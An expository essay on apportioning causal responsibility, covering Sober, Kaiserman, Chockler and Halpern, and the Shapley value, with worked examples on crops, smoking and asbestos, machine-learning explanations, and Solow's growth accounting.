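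Lewontin wrote that one can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event only if the causes are wholly independent. Sober disagrees, and holds that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cause's share to be locally determined, that is, to depend only on facts about the case itself.

Causes don't have to be additive for us to count what each contributed to a single outcome. Suppose Jane's genes supply 100 height particles if she eats well and 80 if she eats badly, while her friend's genes supply 90 and 80. Good food supplies another 60 particles and poor food another 40. At 1 cm per particle, Jane would be 160 cm tall on good food and 120 cm on poor food, and her friend would be 150 cm and 120 cm. The interaction is 160 − 120 − 150 + 120 = 10 cm, so the causes are not additive. But we can still count the particles in the well-fed Jane and find that 100 of the 160 came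 from her genes.

### A difference needs an alternative

A contribution is part of what actually happened, whereas a difference compares what happened with an alternative. Additivity therefore isn't enough to work out how much difference Jane's genes made, because we also need to know which other genes she might have had.

Sober uses a three-by-three table to show how much depends on the comparison. The table below does the same with invented heights in centimetres. Jane has genotype 2 and grew up in environment 2.

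| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| **Genotype 2** | 150 | **160 (Jane)** | 160 |
| **Genotype 3** | 160 | 170 | 170 |

Suppose Jane lives in a population with only genotypes 1 and 2 and environments 1 and 2. Genes make no difference to anyone's height, and people from environment 2 are 10 cm taller than people from environment 1. If the population instead has genotypes 2 and 3 and environments 2 and 3, environment makes no difference, and people with genotype 3 are 10 cm taller than people with genotype 2. With equal numbers of people in each combination of genotype and environment, an analysis of variance would assign all the variation to environment in the first population and all of it to genes in the second, even though Jane's genes, upbringing and height are the same in both.

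The table is also additive. Moving from environment 1 to environment 2 adds 10 cm for every genotype, and genotype 3 is 10 cm taller than the others in every environment. But additivity doesn't determine which change of genotype to consider, or how many of Jane's 160 cm came from her genes.

The conflict disappears once someone names the alternative. Jane's genes made no difference compared with genotype 1, and they made her 10 cm shorter than she would have been with genotype 3. Both statements are true whoever else is in the population. This supports part of the argument in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, where Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021) complain that both sides in the debate over genes and environment infer that, because many causes act together, nobody can distinguish or compare what they do. The inference is hasty, because we can compare the differences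 causes make even when we cannot divide the outcome into contributions.

### Holmes, Watson and backtracking

A cause can also contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it, as Sober illustrates with a case about Holmes and Watson. In a variation on that case, the two men fill a 10-litre tank. Holmes pours in 6 litres and Watson pours in 4, but Watson would have filled the whole tank if Holmes had poured nothing. Holmes therefore contributed 60% of the water but made no difference to how full the tank is.

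Holmes made a difference of 6 litres if we hold fixed what Watson actually poured, and zero if we let Watson respond. The difference could also be 10 litres. Suppose that both men came because Inspector Lestrade asked for their help, and that Holmes would have stayed at home only if Lestrade had asked nobody. Then without Holmes, Watson would not have come either, and the tank would be empty. Philosophers call this backtracking, because we reason from the imagined change back to its causes, and then forward to whatever else those causes would have altered.

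So Holmes made a difference of 6, 0 or 10 litres, depending on what else changes in the alternative we compare with, but his contribution is 6 litres in every case. The difference Jane's genes made is ambiguous in the same way. If she had had different genes, she would probably have had different parents, and so a different home. If we allow the home to change, we measure the effect of genes and home together. To measure the effect of the genes alone, we would have to imagine a child with different genes in the home Jane actually had.

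### Can one cause be "more of a cause"?

People often rank causes that can't be measured in a common unit. A police officer may say that a driver's drunkenness was more of a cause of a crash than the rain. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that such remarks can mean different things. They can mean that one cause contributed a larger part of the outcome. If one company's breach of contract costs someone £100 and another's costs £400, the second breach caused a larger part of the loss. They can also mean that one cause made a larger difference. If Europe would have had a shorter war without its rigid mobilisation schedules, but no war at all without imperialism, then imperialism made the larger difference. Kaiserman cites Sober as equating contribution with difference, but this is a misreading, because Sober says that the two seem interchangeable only in the Newtonian case.

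Kaiserman thinks there is a further sense in which one cause can contribute more than another, and illustrates it with a committee of four. The chair has two votes and the others have one each, and a motion needs three of the five votes to pass. All four vote not to replace some old equipment, which later injures an employee. No member could have prevented the injury by voting differently, and nobody caused a separate part of it. Still, the chair seems to have contributed more than the others.

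Kaiserman doesn't conclude that causation itself comes in degrees. Two people with joined hands can surround a tree, and although neither surrounds it "more", the one with longer arms contributes more to surrounding it. Similarly, several events can cause something together while contributing to different degrees. If events C1 to Cn jointly caused an effect E, Kaiserman defines the degree for any one of them, Ci, as

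P(E | Ci) / [P(E | C1) + … + P(E | Cn)],

where P(E | Ci) is the probability of the effect given that event. Suppose that each member had a 50% chance of voting for the motion, independently of the others. Given the chair's two votes, the motion passes if at least one other member agrees, which has a probability of 0.875. Given an ordinary member's vote, it passes if the chair agrees or if both remaining members do, which has a probability of 0.625. The chair and one other member are enough to pass the motion. Within that pair, the chair's degree of contribution is 0.875/1.5, or 58%, and the other member's is 42%.

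These percentages depend on more than what actually happened. Kaiserman says that dividing by the sum cancels out the effect of how likely the injury was anyway, but it does so only partly. With the same votes and the same result, the chair's degree of contribution would be 50.5% if each member had a 90% chance of voting for the motion, and 71% if each had a 10% chance. The degree also depends on which causes one lists, as Kaiserman accepts. Drunkenness may contribute 60% when the only other cause listed is rain, and much less once the list includes the tyres and the slope of the road.

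Backtracking also causes trouble for the formula. Suppose one ordinary member tends to vote for motions in winter, while everyone else tends to vote for them in summer. That member's vote for a motion is then a sign that it is winter and that the others probably voted against, so the formula gives it a lower degree than another ordinary member's vote. Kaiserman avoids this by calculating the probabilities as if someone had forced the member to vote that way, which breaks the link with the season.

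Other measures rank the same votes differently. Kaiserman describes one by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, which takes the groups of votes that were just enough to pass the motion and scores each member by how many of those groups include them. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define a cause's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. N is 1 for every member of this committee, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

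| Measure | Chair | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 2 | 1 |
| Groups just large enough that include the member | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of the injury given the member's vote | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Difference made by switching the member's vote alone | none | none |

Only the first row measures contributions in a common unit, and it divides the votes for the motion, not the injury. The other rows concern what might have happened. *How much did each of the authors of this paper causally contribute* (Beebee, Baron, Braddon-Mitchell and two co-authors, 2025) argues that no single thing deserves the name "causation by degree", and that other things that do come in degrees can explain our practices. The committee example supports the first point, since the chair's lead over an ordinary member can be 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 7 to 5 or nothing,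 depending on the measure.

The choice can matter a good deal in ethics. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio discusses theorists who hold that civilians are not liable to attack in war because they typically contribute very little to an unjust threat. Their argument assumes that causation comes in degrees, which Sartorio denies. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* replies that Sartorio has not adequately explained why causation seems to so many people to come in degrees.

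### How people assign responsibility

*Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes an experiment in which three athletes competed in turn, each scoring up to 10 points, and their team needed 15 points to qualify. If the first two scored fewer than 5 points between them, the team could not qualify whatever the third scored. Participants still blamed the third athlete more for a low score than for a high one. They assigned less blame when the result was already settled, but only if they were told that later athletes knew the earlier scores.

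A theory based only on the difference an athlete actually made cannot explain this, because a better score would not have changed the result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider what would have happened in other situations. If the others had done somewhat better, a strong third performance would have saved the team, while a weak one might not have.

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each cause a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to his death. But if one had not fired, the death would have depended on the other, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013) gives their example of an 11-person vote.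 If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote decides the result and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. The responsibilities add up to 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of the victory.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado report mixed results from a test of the formula on a four-player game. The team won only if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. When all four failed, the formula gave A a responsibility of 1/3, because C and D would both have had to succeed before A's failure mattered. A's responsibility would have fallen to 1/4 if only B had succeeded, and risen to 1 if only C and D had. Participants' blame changed in the predicted direction in both cases. The formula also predicted that A's blame would rise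 when only C succeeded, but it did not rise significantly. When everyone failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although the formula gives all four the same responsibility. One explanation is that there are more ways to make C's or D's failure decisive. Another is that people had already judged C and D more critical to success, since nobody else could do their part.

People's causal judgements also depend on things that have little to do with either contribution or difference. According to studies that Gerstenberg and Lagnado review, people assign more causal responsibility to someone who deliberately wets a road than to a rain shower that makes it equally slippery. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, note that people call lightning more of a cause of a burning tree than oxygen, partly because lightning is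 rare. When the researchers systematically varied the probabilities of events, they found several patterns that existing theories did not describe well. People evidently judge causes in degrees, but their judgements mix what a cause did with how unusual it was and what someone intended, so they are poor evidence that an outcome has a natural division that we could measure.

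## Formulas that divide a joint result fairly: the Shapley value

People sometimes have to divide an outcome that has no natural division. Business partners must split a profit that none of them could have earned alone, and a court may have to split damages between two companies whose products together made someone ill. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players gains by cooperating. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists now also apply the rule to causes, treating fertiliser and water, for example, as two "players" that jointly produce a harvest.

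### The average over all orders

Shapley's rule gives each player the average of what it adds, taken over all the orders in which the players could join the group. Two causes have only two orders. One cause adds Y10 − Y00 if it comes first and Y11 − Y01 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is

φ1 = ½(Y10 − Y00) + ½(Y11 − Y01).

The other cause's value is

φ2 = ½(Y01 − Y00) + ½(Y11 − Y10).

The values add up to Y11 − Y00, the whole gain. Because a cause's effect when added last exceeds its effect when added first by exactly the interaction, we can also write

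φ1 = (Y10 − Y00) + ½(Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00).

Each cause's share is therefore the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction. In the original crop, fertiliser's share is 2 + 7 = 9 units and water's is 4 + 7 = 11, the same averages as before.

For n causes, let v(S) be the gain over the starting point when only the causes in the group S are present. The value of cause i is

φi = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

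where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three causes, for example, a cause's effect when added first has a weight of 1/3, its effect when added to either one of the others has a weight of 1/6, and its effect when added last has a weight of 1/3. The formula needs an outcome for every combination of causes, which means 8 outcomes for three causes and 1,024 for ten.

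### What the axioms assume

Shapley derived the rule from three requirements, or axioms, to define the payoff a player can expect from a cooperative game (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists them as four, and each of the four assumes something extra when the players are causes.

The efficiency axiom requires the shares to add up to the whole gain. Partners want this so that none of the money is left undistributed. For causes, it means that the effect of the interaction must be divided among the listed causes. A climate modeller who reports 2 units for fertiliser, 4 for water and 14 for the combination has rejected this axiom.

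Symmetry requires equal shares for two causes that add the same amount to every combination of the others. This assumes that only the outcomes in the table matter. The shares don't depend on which cause came earlier, whether one produced the other, or whether one was a crime and the other was bad weather.

The null-player axiom gives no credit to a cause that doesn't change the outcome in any combination. This is hard to dispute if we know the outcome of every combination.

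Additivity says that if a result is the sum of two separate results, each cause's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the parts. A rule that divides the crop's gain of 20 units in proportion to the effect each cause has alone violates additivity, although it satisfies the other three axioms. Fertiliser adds 2 units alone and water adds 4, so fertiliser gets 6.7 and water gets 13.3. Suppose the farm has a second field, where fertiliser adds 4 units and water adds 2, without any interaction. If the farmer applies the proportional rule to each field separately, fertiliser gets 6.7 + 4 = 10.7 units. If the farmer first adds the fields together, fertiliser and water each add 6 units alone and 26 together, so fertiliser gets 13. The Shapley value gives fertiliser 13 units with both methods.

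The case of two causes shows why only one rule satisfies all four axioms. We can write the crop's gain as the sum of three gains: 2 units that need only fertiliser, 4 units that need only water, and 14 units that need both. Fertiliser gets all of the 2 units because water is a null player there, and water gets all of the 4 for the same reason. The two causes play identical roles in producing the 14 units, so symmetry and efficiency give them 7 each. By additivity, fertiliser's total share is 2 + 7 = 9 units and water's is 4 + 7 = 11. The argument extends to any number of causes, and always divides the interaction among a group of causes equally between its members.

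Additivity has attracted the most suspicion. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their list. One worry is that a rule for dividing this harvest shouldn't have to work for the sum of any two games one could invent. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms still single out the Shapley value if we apply them only to games built by adding and subtracting parts of the game at hand, as in the argument about the crop.

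In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young showed that additivity and the null-player axiom can be replaced by the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each combination. The proportional rule fails this requirement too. If water alone added 1 unit instead of 4, while fertiliser still added 2 units when applied first and 16 when applied last, the proportional rule would raise fertiliser's share from 6.7 to 11.3, even though fertiliser's own effects had not changed. These results make additivity easier to accept, but they still rely on symmetry, which splits the interaction in half when there are two causes.

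### Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. They use risks from a 1986 Norwegian study.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smoker** | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| **Smoker** | 0.95% | 4.51% |

The interaction is 4.51 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.12 = 3.01 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk with both exposures. (In the study that Berrington de González and Cox discuss, the effects of smoking and asbestos were close to additive.)

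Courts often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Without smoking, the risk for asbestos workers who smoked would have been 0.67% instead of 4.51%. If smoking never prevents cancer and nothing else distinguishes the groups, then smoking was a but-for cause of (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51 = 85% of the cancers among people with both exposures. The same calculation for asbestos gives (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51 = 79%. The shares add up to 164% because both calculations count the many workers who would have avoided cancer if either exposure had been absent.

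To get shares that add up to 100%, Luo and colleagues sort the patients by what would have happened to each under the other exposures. They can't tell which group a patient belongs to, but the four risks limit how large each group can be.

| The worker would develop cancer | Proportion of patients | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| only with both exposures | 67–79% | 50% | 50% |
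| with smoking, but not with asbestos alone | 6–18% | 100% | 0% |
| with asbestos, but not with smoking alone | 0–12% | 0% | 100% |
| with either exposure alone | 0–12% | 50% | 50% |
| with neither exposure | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging the shares over all the patients gives 51.77% for smoking and 45.57% for asbestos. The remaining 2.66% is background risk, which neither exposure explains. These averages don't depend on the uncertain sizes of the groups. For each additional worker who needed both exposures, one more would have developed cancer with either one, and each of the groups in which a single exposure is to blame would have one fewer. Smoking would then lose one full share and gain two half shares.

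The Shapley value gives the same result. Smoking adds 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 points when added first and 4.51 − 0.67 = 3.84 when added last. The average is 2.335 points, which is 51.77% of 4.51. Asbestos adds 0.55 points first and 3.56 last, an average of 2.055, or 45.57%. The results agree because the shares in the table are the Shapley values for each kind of patient. The exposure added last gets all the credit if the patient needed both to become ill, and the one added first gets it if either would have been enough. Averaged over the two orders, each exposure gets a half in both cases. By additivity, averaging the patients' Shapley values gives the Shapley value of the average risk.

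The calculation assumes that neither exposure prevents cancer in anyone and that, after adjusting for what the researchers measured, the exposure groups don't differ in other ways that affect cancer (no confounding). Luo and colleagues also assume that smoking and asbestos exposure don't affect each other. If a man took up smoking only because of the habits at his asbestos plant, his risk without that job would have been 0.12%, so comparing 4.51% with 0.95% would understate the job's effect on him. RL training and reasoning length violate this last assumption, since RL training tends to lengthen a model's reasoning.

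Even when all these assumptions hold, someone still has to choose the shares for each kind of patient. Luo and colleagues show the results of three other rules. Their "balanced" rule assigns more responsibility to the patient's own vulnerability. A smoking-oriented rule and a workplace-oriented rule each treat one exposure as more blameworthy. The workplace-oriented rule assigns asbestos 20% of the responsibility even for a cancer that smoking alone would have caused, because the employer created a hazardous environment.

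| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for active causes | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| Balanced | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

The last two rules give ranges because the sizes of the groups no longer cancel out. The ranges are only about one percentage point wide, so uncertainty about the patients matters far less than the choice of rule. That choice determines whether smoking or asbestos is assigned most of the responsibility. But with different risks, all the rules can rank the same cause first. Luo and colleagues repeat the calculation with an invented risk of 4% for asbestos alone, leaving the other risks unchanged. Asbestos then gets the largest share under all four rules, ranging from 45% to 88%.

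Some courts attribute a disease to an exposure only if the exposure more than doubled the risk, which corresponds to a but-for share above 50%. *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011) concerned an employee with mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, who had been exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%, a but-for share of 15%. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer fully responsible because it had materially increased the risk.

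### Splitting a cause into parts

The Shapley value also depends on how we count the causes. If two causes produce an effect only when both are present, as the genetic variant and a normal diet do in phenylketonuria, each gets half the credit. But a child develops phenylketonuria only after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. If we count the two copies separately, the disorder has three necessary causes and each gets a third. The genetic share rises from half to two thirds, although both descriptions are correct and the harm is the same.

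Lawyers could exploit this. Suppose the asbestos company's lawyer points out that the smoking needed both a company to sell the cigarettes and a worker to smoke them. The interaction of 3.01 points now has three necessary causes, two of them on the smoking side. Smoking's share rises from 52% to 63%, and asbestos's falls from 46% to 34%. The tobacco company's lawyer might instead divide the asbestos exposure into the manufacturer's supply of the material and the employer's failure to provide masks, assuming that masks would have prevented all exposure. If smoking remains a single cause, its share is 41% and asbestos's is 57%. If both smoking and asbestos exposure are divided in two, the shares return to 52% and 46%.

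Splitting a cause can also reduce the combined share of its parts. Suppose the water in the original crop example comes from two wells, either of which supplies enough. Fertiliser now comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 2. In the rest, there is already water, so it adds 16. Its value rises from 9 to (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 16) = 11.3, which leaves less for the wells. If the water instead comes from one well through a pump and a pipe, both necessary, fertiliser's value falls to 6.7.

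| Description of the water supply | Fertiliser | Water |
|---|---|---|
| One cause | 9.0 (45%) | 11.0 (55%) |
| Two wells, either sufficient | 11.3 (57%) | 8.7 (43%) |
| A pump and a pipe, both necessary | 6.7 (33%) | 13.3 (67%) |

Kumar and colleagues derive the formula for duplicate causes in a setting where applying it could cause harm. They imagine a model that uses a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, and another variable that matches it perfectly. Two auditors of the same model could report different amounts of influence for the sensitive characteristic, depending on whether they counted the matching variable as a separate player.

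Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value treats chosen groups of players as units. If the pump and pipe form one group, their combined share is 11 again, however many parts the group has. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend such groups for economic models, where several prices may move together. Grouping protects the result from arbitrary splitting, but someone has to choose the groups.

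When causes vary continuously, one can also raise them all together in small steps and add up what each contributes at every step, instead of switching each cause on all at once. This method builds on *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), which extended the Shapley value to games with so many players that no single one matters. Suppose that a box with a square base grows from nothing to 1 metre high and 1 metre wide. Its volume is height × width². The ordinary Shapley value gives half of the volume to height and half to width, since neither produces any volume alone. Raising them together gives height a third and width two thirds, because width enters the formula twice. Both methods have axioms to support them.

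### Choosing the baseline and the scale

Every Shapley value divides the gap between an outcome and some starting point, and a different starting point can change a cause's share or even its sign. Computer scientists use the method to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, and they often take the average case as the starting point. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as one of the most popular methods for this purpose. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, or features, it gives the value of feature i as

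βi(xi − μi),

where βi is the weight the model gives the feature, xi is this person's value and μi is the average. Suppose that a lender's model adds 2 points to a credit score for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. If the average income is £28,000, income contributes +4 points to the applicant's score. If the average is £35,000, it contributes −10. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Heritability depends on the population for a similar reason.

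Shapley values can also depend on the scale used for the result, as interaction does. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique? (2021)* examines whether a model's Shapley values agree when the same prediction is reported as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), as a probability or as a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that a lender starts from log-odds of −3.5 that an applicant will repay. A steady job adds 1, a clean credit record adds 3, and the lender approves anyone with a probability above 50%. In log-odds, the job gets 25% of the credit. The probability of repayment is 3% with neither advantage, 8% with only the job, 38% with only the clean record and 62% with both, so the job still gets about 25% of the credit on this scale. But the lender approves the loan only if the applicant has both advantages, so the job gets 50% of the credit for the decision.

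For smoking and asbestos, the choice of scale hardly changes how the credit is divided. Smoking gets 53% of the increase in risk from 0.12% to 4.51% when risk is measured in raw units, and 55% when it is measured in logarithms.

### Disputes in machine learning

Anyone who has a machine-learning model can compute its output for any input, but Shapley values also require its output when some features are absent. Most models need a value for every feature, so researchers must decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and different decisions lead to different Shapley values.

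One approach fixes the values of the features in the group S and averages the model's output over the cases that share those values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this can give credit to a feature the model ignores. In their example, the model returns y² and ignores x. Nearly every case in the data has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the rare case is 25. Since no other case has x = 5 or y = 5, knowing either value reveals the other, so x and y each get half of the difference, or about 11 points. They also trained a simple model on real data from 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the ten features, but this approach gave credit to the other seven as well.

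This is consistent with the null-player axiom. The axioms apply to v(S), the average output given what we know, rather than directly to the model, and x changes that average. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which gives each absent feature its value in a chosen reference case, so the unused x gets zero credit. They prove a uniqueness result for this version, but point out that the literature contains many versions of the Shapley value, which give very different answers. They therefore consider it "meaningless" to defend any of them by citing Shapley's theorem.

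Another problem with replacing features independently, as Frye and colleagues note, is that it can create impossible people, such as someone who has never married and is also a husband. Such people don't occur in the training data, so training doesn't constrain the model's output for them. According to Kumar and colleagues, other researchers have exploited this by building a model that discriminates against real people but treats the artificial combinations fairly, so that its Shapley values don't reveal the discrimination.

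Whether an unused feature should get credit depends on the question. Kumar and colleagues point out that crediting such a feature can help reveal discrimination through a proxy, as when a lender uses postcodes that closely track race. For someone who wants to know what would happen if the applicant's unused feature changed, the credit should be zero.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the equal division of interactions. If a model multiplies several independent features, each of which averages zero, every feature gets the same share whatever its value. If two features have values of 1 and 100, for example, each gets 50 of the product. They also object, more practically, that people want to know how to get a better result and can't learn this from the Shapley value. Their example is a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages zero across the population and has a variance of 1. Someone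 with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and x has a Shapley value of +2. This person might conclude that a higher x would help, but any change would lower the score.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability (2023)* makes a different objection. It counts a feature as relevant to a prediction if the feature belongs to a minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction, and shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values while relevant ones have zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability (2023)* proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one. For example, a lender might approve only people with both a job and a clean record, where half of all applicants have each, independently. An applicant with a clean record and no job is refused. Having no job alone guarantees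 the refusal, so the clean record is irrelevant in this sense, but its Shapley value is +1/8.

This case is less damaging, because a clean record does improve an applicant's chances when the lender knows nothing about the job. The reversed rankings, however, would mislead someone looking for the facts that settled a decision. A single score can't both identify those facts and measure the average effect of adding each one.

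### Letting the causal order decide

Frye and colleagues respond to some of these problems by giving up symmetry. Their asymmetric Shapley values still average over orders, but some orders can count more than others. For two causes, if the order that starts with fertiliser has weight w, fertiliser gets

w(Y10 − Y00) + (1 − w)(Y11 − Y01).

In the crop example, fertiliser's credit is 2w + 16(1 − w). By choosing w, we can give fertiliser any share from 10% to 80% of the gain and still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, because only symmetry requires w to be a half.

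Frye and colleagues use knowledge about causes to choose the weights. If one feature influences another, they can allow only orders that put the cause before the effect. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including marital status and education, because a person's age can affect their education but not the reverse. Only one order in 495 meets this condition. Sex had a fairly small value when all orders counted equally, but it had the largest value of any feature when only the allowed orders counted, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so when it comes before them, it gets the credit for the information about income that it shares with them.

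This is an improvement when the investigator wants to credit a root cause with everything that follows from it. But Frye and colleagues also describe a version that puts immediate causes first, and it fits the same causal knowledge equally well. Advertisers use a similar convention called "last-click" attribution. If a customer sees a display advertisement, later clicks on a search advertisement and then buys something, the search advertisement gets all the credit. Luo and colleagues criticise this practice because display advertisements can make people more likely to respond to search advertisements later.

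Kumar and colleagues object that asymmetric values are sensitive to how much the investigator knows about the causes. This objection seems weaker when the subject is causes in the world, where more knowledge ought to affect the answer. A bigger difficulty is that a causal diagram shows only which causes influence which others, so the investigator must still decide whether to credit an effect to the original cause or to the one through which it acted.

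### Shorrocks and economic models

Economists often need to explain a figure that depends on many inputs, such as the level of inequality in a country. They commonly remove the inputs from a model one at a time, but the contribution they assign to each input then depends on the order of removal. Anthony Shorrocks proposed a solution in a 1999 paper, later published as *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013). His method treats the inputs as players and the figure as their joint result, then calculates each input's Shapley value. It works for any quantity that economists can recalculate with some of the inputs removed.

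Audoly and colleagues illustrate it with the equation

Y = β0 + β1X1 + β2X2 + β3X2X3.

X1 acts independently, so it gets β1X1 in every order. X2 gets β2X2 plus half of the interaction β3X2X3, and X3 gets the other half, although X3 does nothing unless X2 is present. The constant β0 is not divided because it belongs to the starting point. The applications Audoly and colleagues list include the roles of savings, income, returns and inheritances in building wealth, and racial differences in wealth. They consider the method underused and argue that it especially suits models in which inputs interact, since the shares always add up and don't depend on an arbitrary order.

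This is a reasonable argument for using the method to summarise a model. An economist who removes inputs in one order also relies on a convention, and a less visible one. But the average hides how much an input's effect varies with the order. Fertiliser has the same Shapley value for a crop where it adds 9 units in either order as for one where it adds 2 in one order and 16 in the other. Audoly and colleagues praise a study of retirement saving that reports one order in its main text and then checks several others. Reporting the lowest and highest effects beside the average would also show readers how much the order matters. The method can also divide the variation that a statistical model explains, and the shares then depend on the population, as heritability does. Other researchers have used it to divide progress in language models between better algorithms and greater computing power.

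### Uniqueness and causal fact

Shapley's theorem proves that exactly one rule satisfies the axioms for a given set of players and table of results, but not that fertiliser produced 9 of the 20 extra units. Two agronomists could agree on all four yields and on every prediction about what fertiliser and water will do in these fields, and still disagree about whether to credit fertiliser with 9 units or 6.7.

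People can still use the rule to divide money. If a court valued the worker's cancer at £100,000 and followed the equal-shares rule, the tobacco company would owe £51,770 and the asbestos company £45,570, and the worker would bear the remaining £2,660, the share attributed to background risk. A judge who learned that the asbestos company had hidden the danger might reasonably reject symmetry and make it pay more, without disputing any of the four risks.

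## Dividing economic growth between inputs and technology

To divide a country's growth between capital, labor and technology, economists use weights based on market incomes. Firms pay out the value of what they produce as wages to workers and as profits, interest and rent to the owners of capital. Growth accounting weights the growth of each input by its share of this income. If capital receives a third of national income, a 3% rise in the capital stock counts for 1 percentage point of growth. Economists attribute any growth that the weighted inputs don't account for to technology.

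### From a production function to a residual

The method starts from a production function, a formula for the output that an economy can produce from its inputs. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, gives the standard version as

Q = A × F(K, L),

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. A better technology raises output by the same percentage whatever the mix of inputs, which economists call Hicks-neutral technical change. Over a short period, the growth rates are related by

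gQ = εK gK + εL gL + gA.

Each g is a growth rate, and εK is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%. Nobody can observe εK directly. But a competitive firm rents machines until the last one adds only as much to revenue as it costs. If every firm does this, the extra output from one more unit of capital equals its rental price r, measured in units of output. Then εK = rK/Q, which is capital's share of income, sK. The same argument applies to labour, so

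gA = gQ − sK gK − sL gL.

The national accounts contain estimates of everything on the right-hand side. Suppose that output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and that capital receives a third of income. Capital then contributes 1.33 percentage points and labour 0.67, which leaves 1 point. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured inputs don't account for, and economists call its growth, gA, the Solow residual.

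### Solow's figures for the United States

The name comes from Robert Solow, who published this derivation in 1957. Other economists had already calculated similar residuals, but Hulten credits Solow with linking the residual to an explicit production function. Solow used annual data on the private non-farm economy of the United States from 1909 to 1949. He needed output per hour of work, capital per hour of work and the share of income that went to the owners of property, which was roughly a third. To estimate the capital in use, he reduced each year's capital stock by the percentage of workers unemployed that year. He then calculated the residual for each year and chained the results into an index of technology.

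The index rose from 1 to 1.809 over the forty years, while output per hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275 in constant prices. Solow divided $1.275 by 1.809 and found that an hour of work would have produced about $0.705 with the capital of 1949 and the technology of 1909. He therefore credited capital with 8 of the extra 65 cents, or about an eighth, and technology with the other seven eighths.

### What the income shares have to measure

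Capital's one-third share of income measures its marginal effect on output only under strong assumptions. The whole economy must have a stable production function, and Solow wrote that taking one seriously requires more than a "willing suspension of disbelief". Firms must also compete. If they have market power, they pay workers less than the value of what the last worker adds, so labour's income share understates its effect on output. The standard method also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Paying capital and labour their marginal products then uses up exactly the value of output.

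Another condition is that owners of capital collect the whole benefit of their investment. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) considers firms that learn to produce more efficiently by investing, and whose competitors copy what they learn. Suppose a 1% rise in the capital stock adds an extra 0.1% to output in this way. If capital grows by 4% a year, it then accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the residual. The investors don't receive this benefit, so it can't be measured from income shares.

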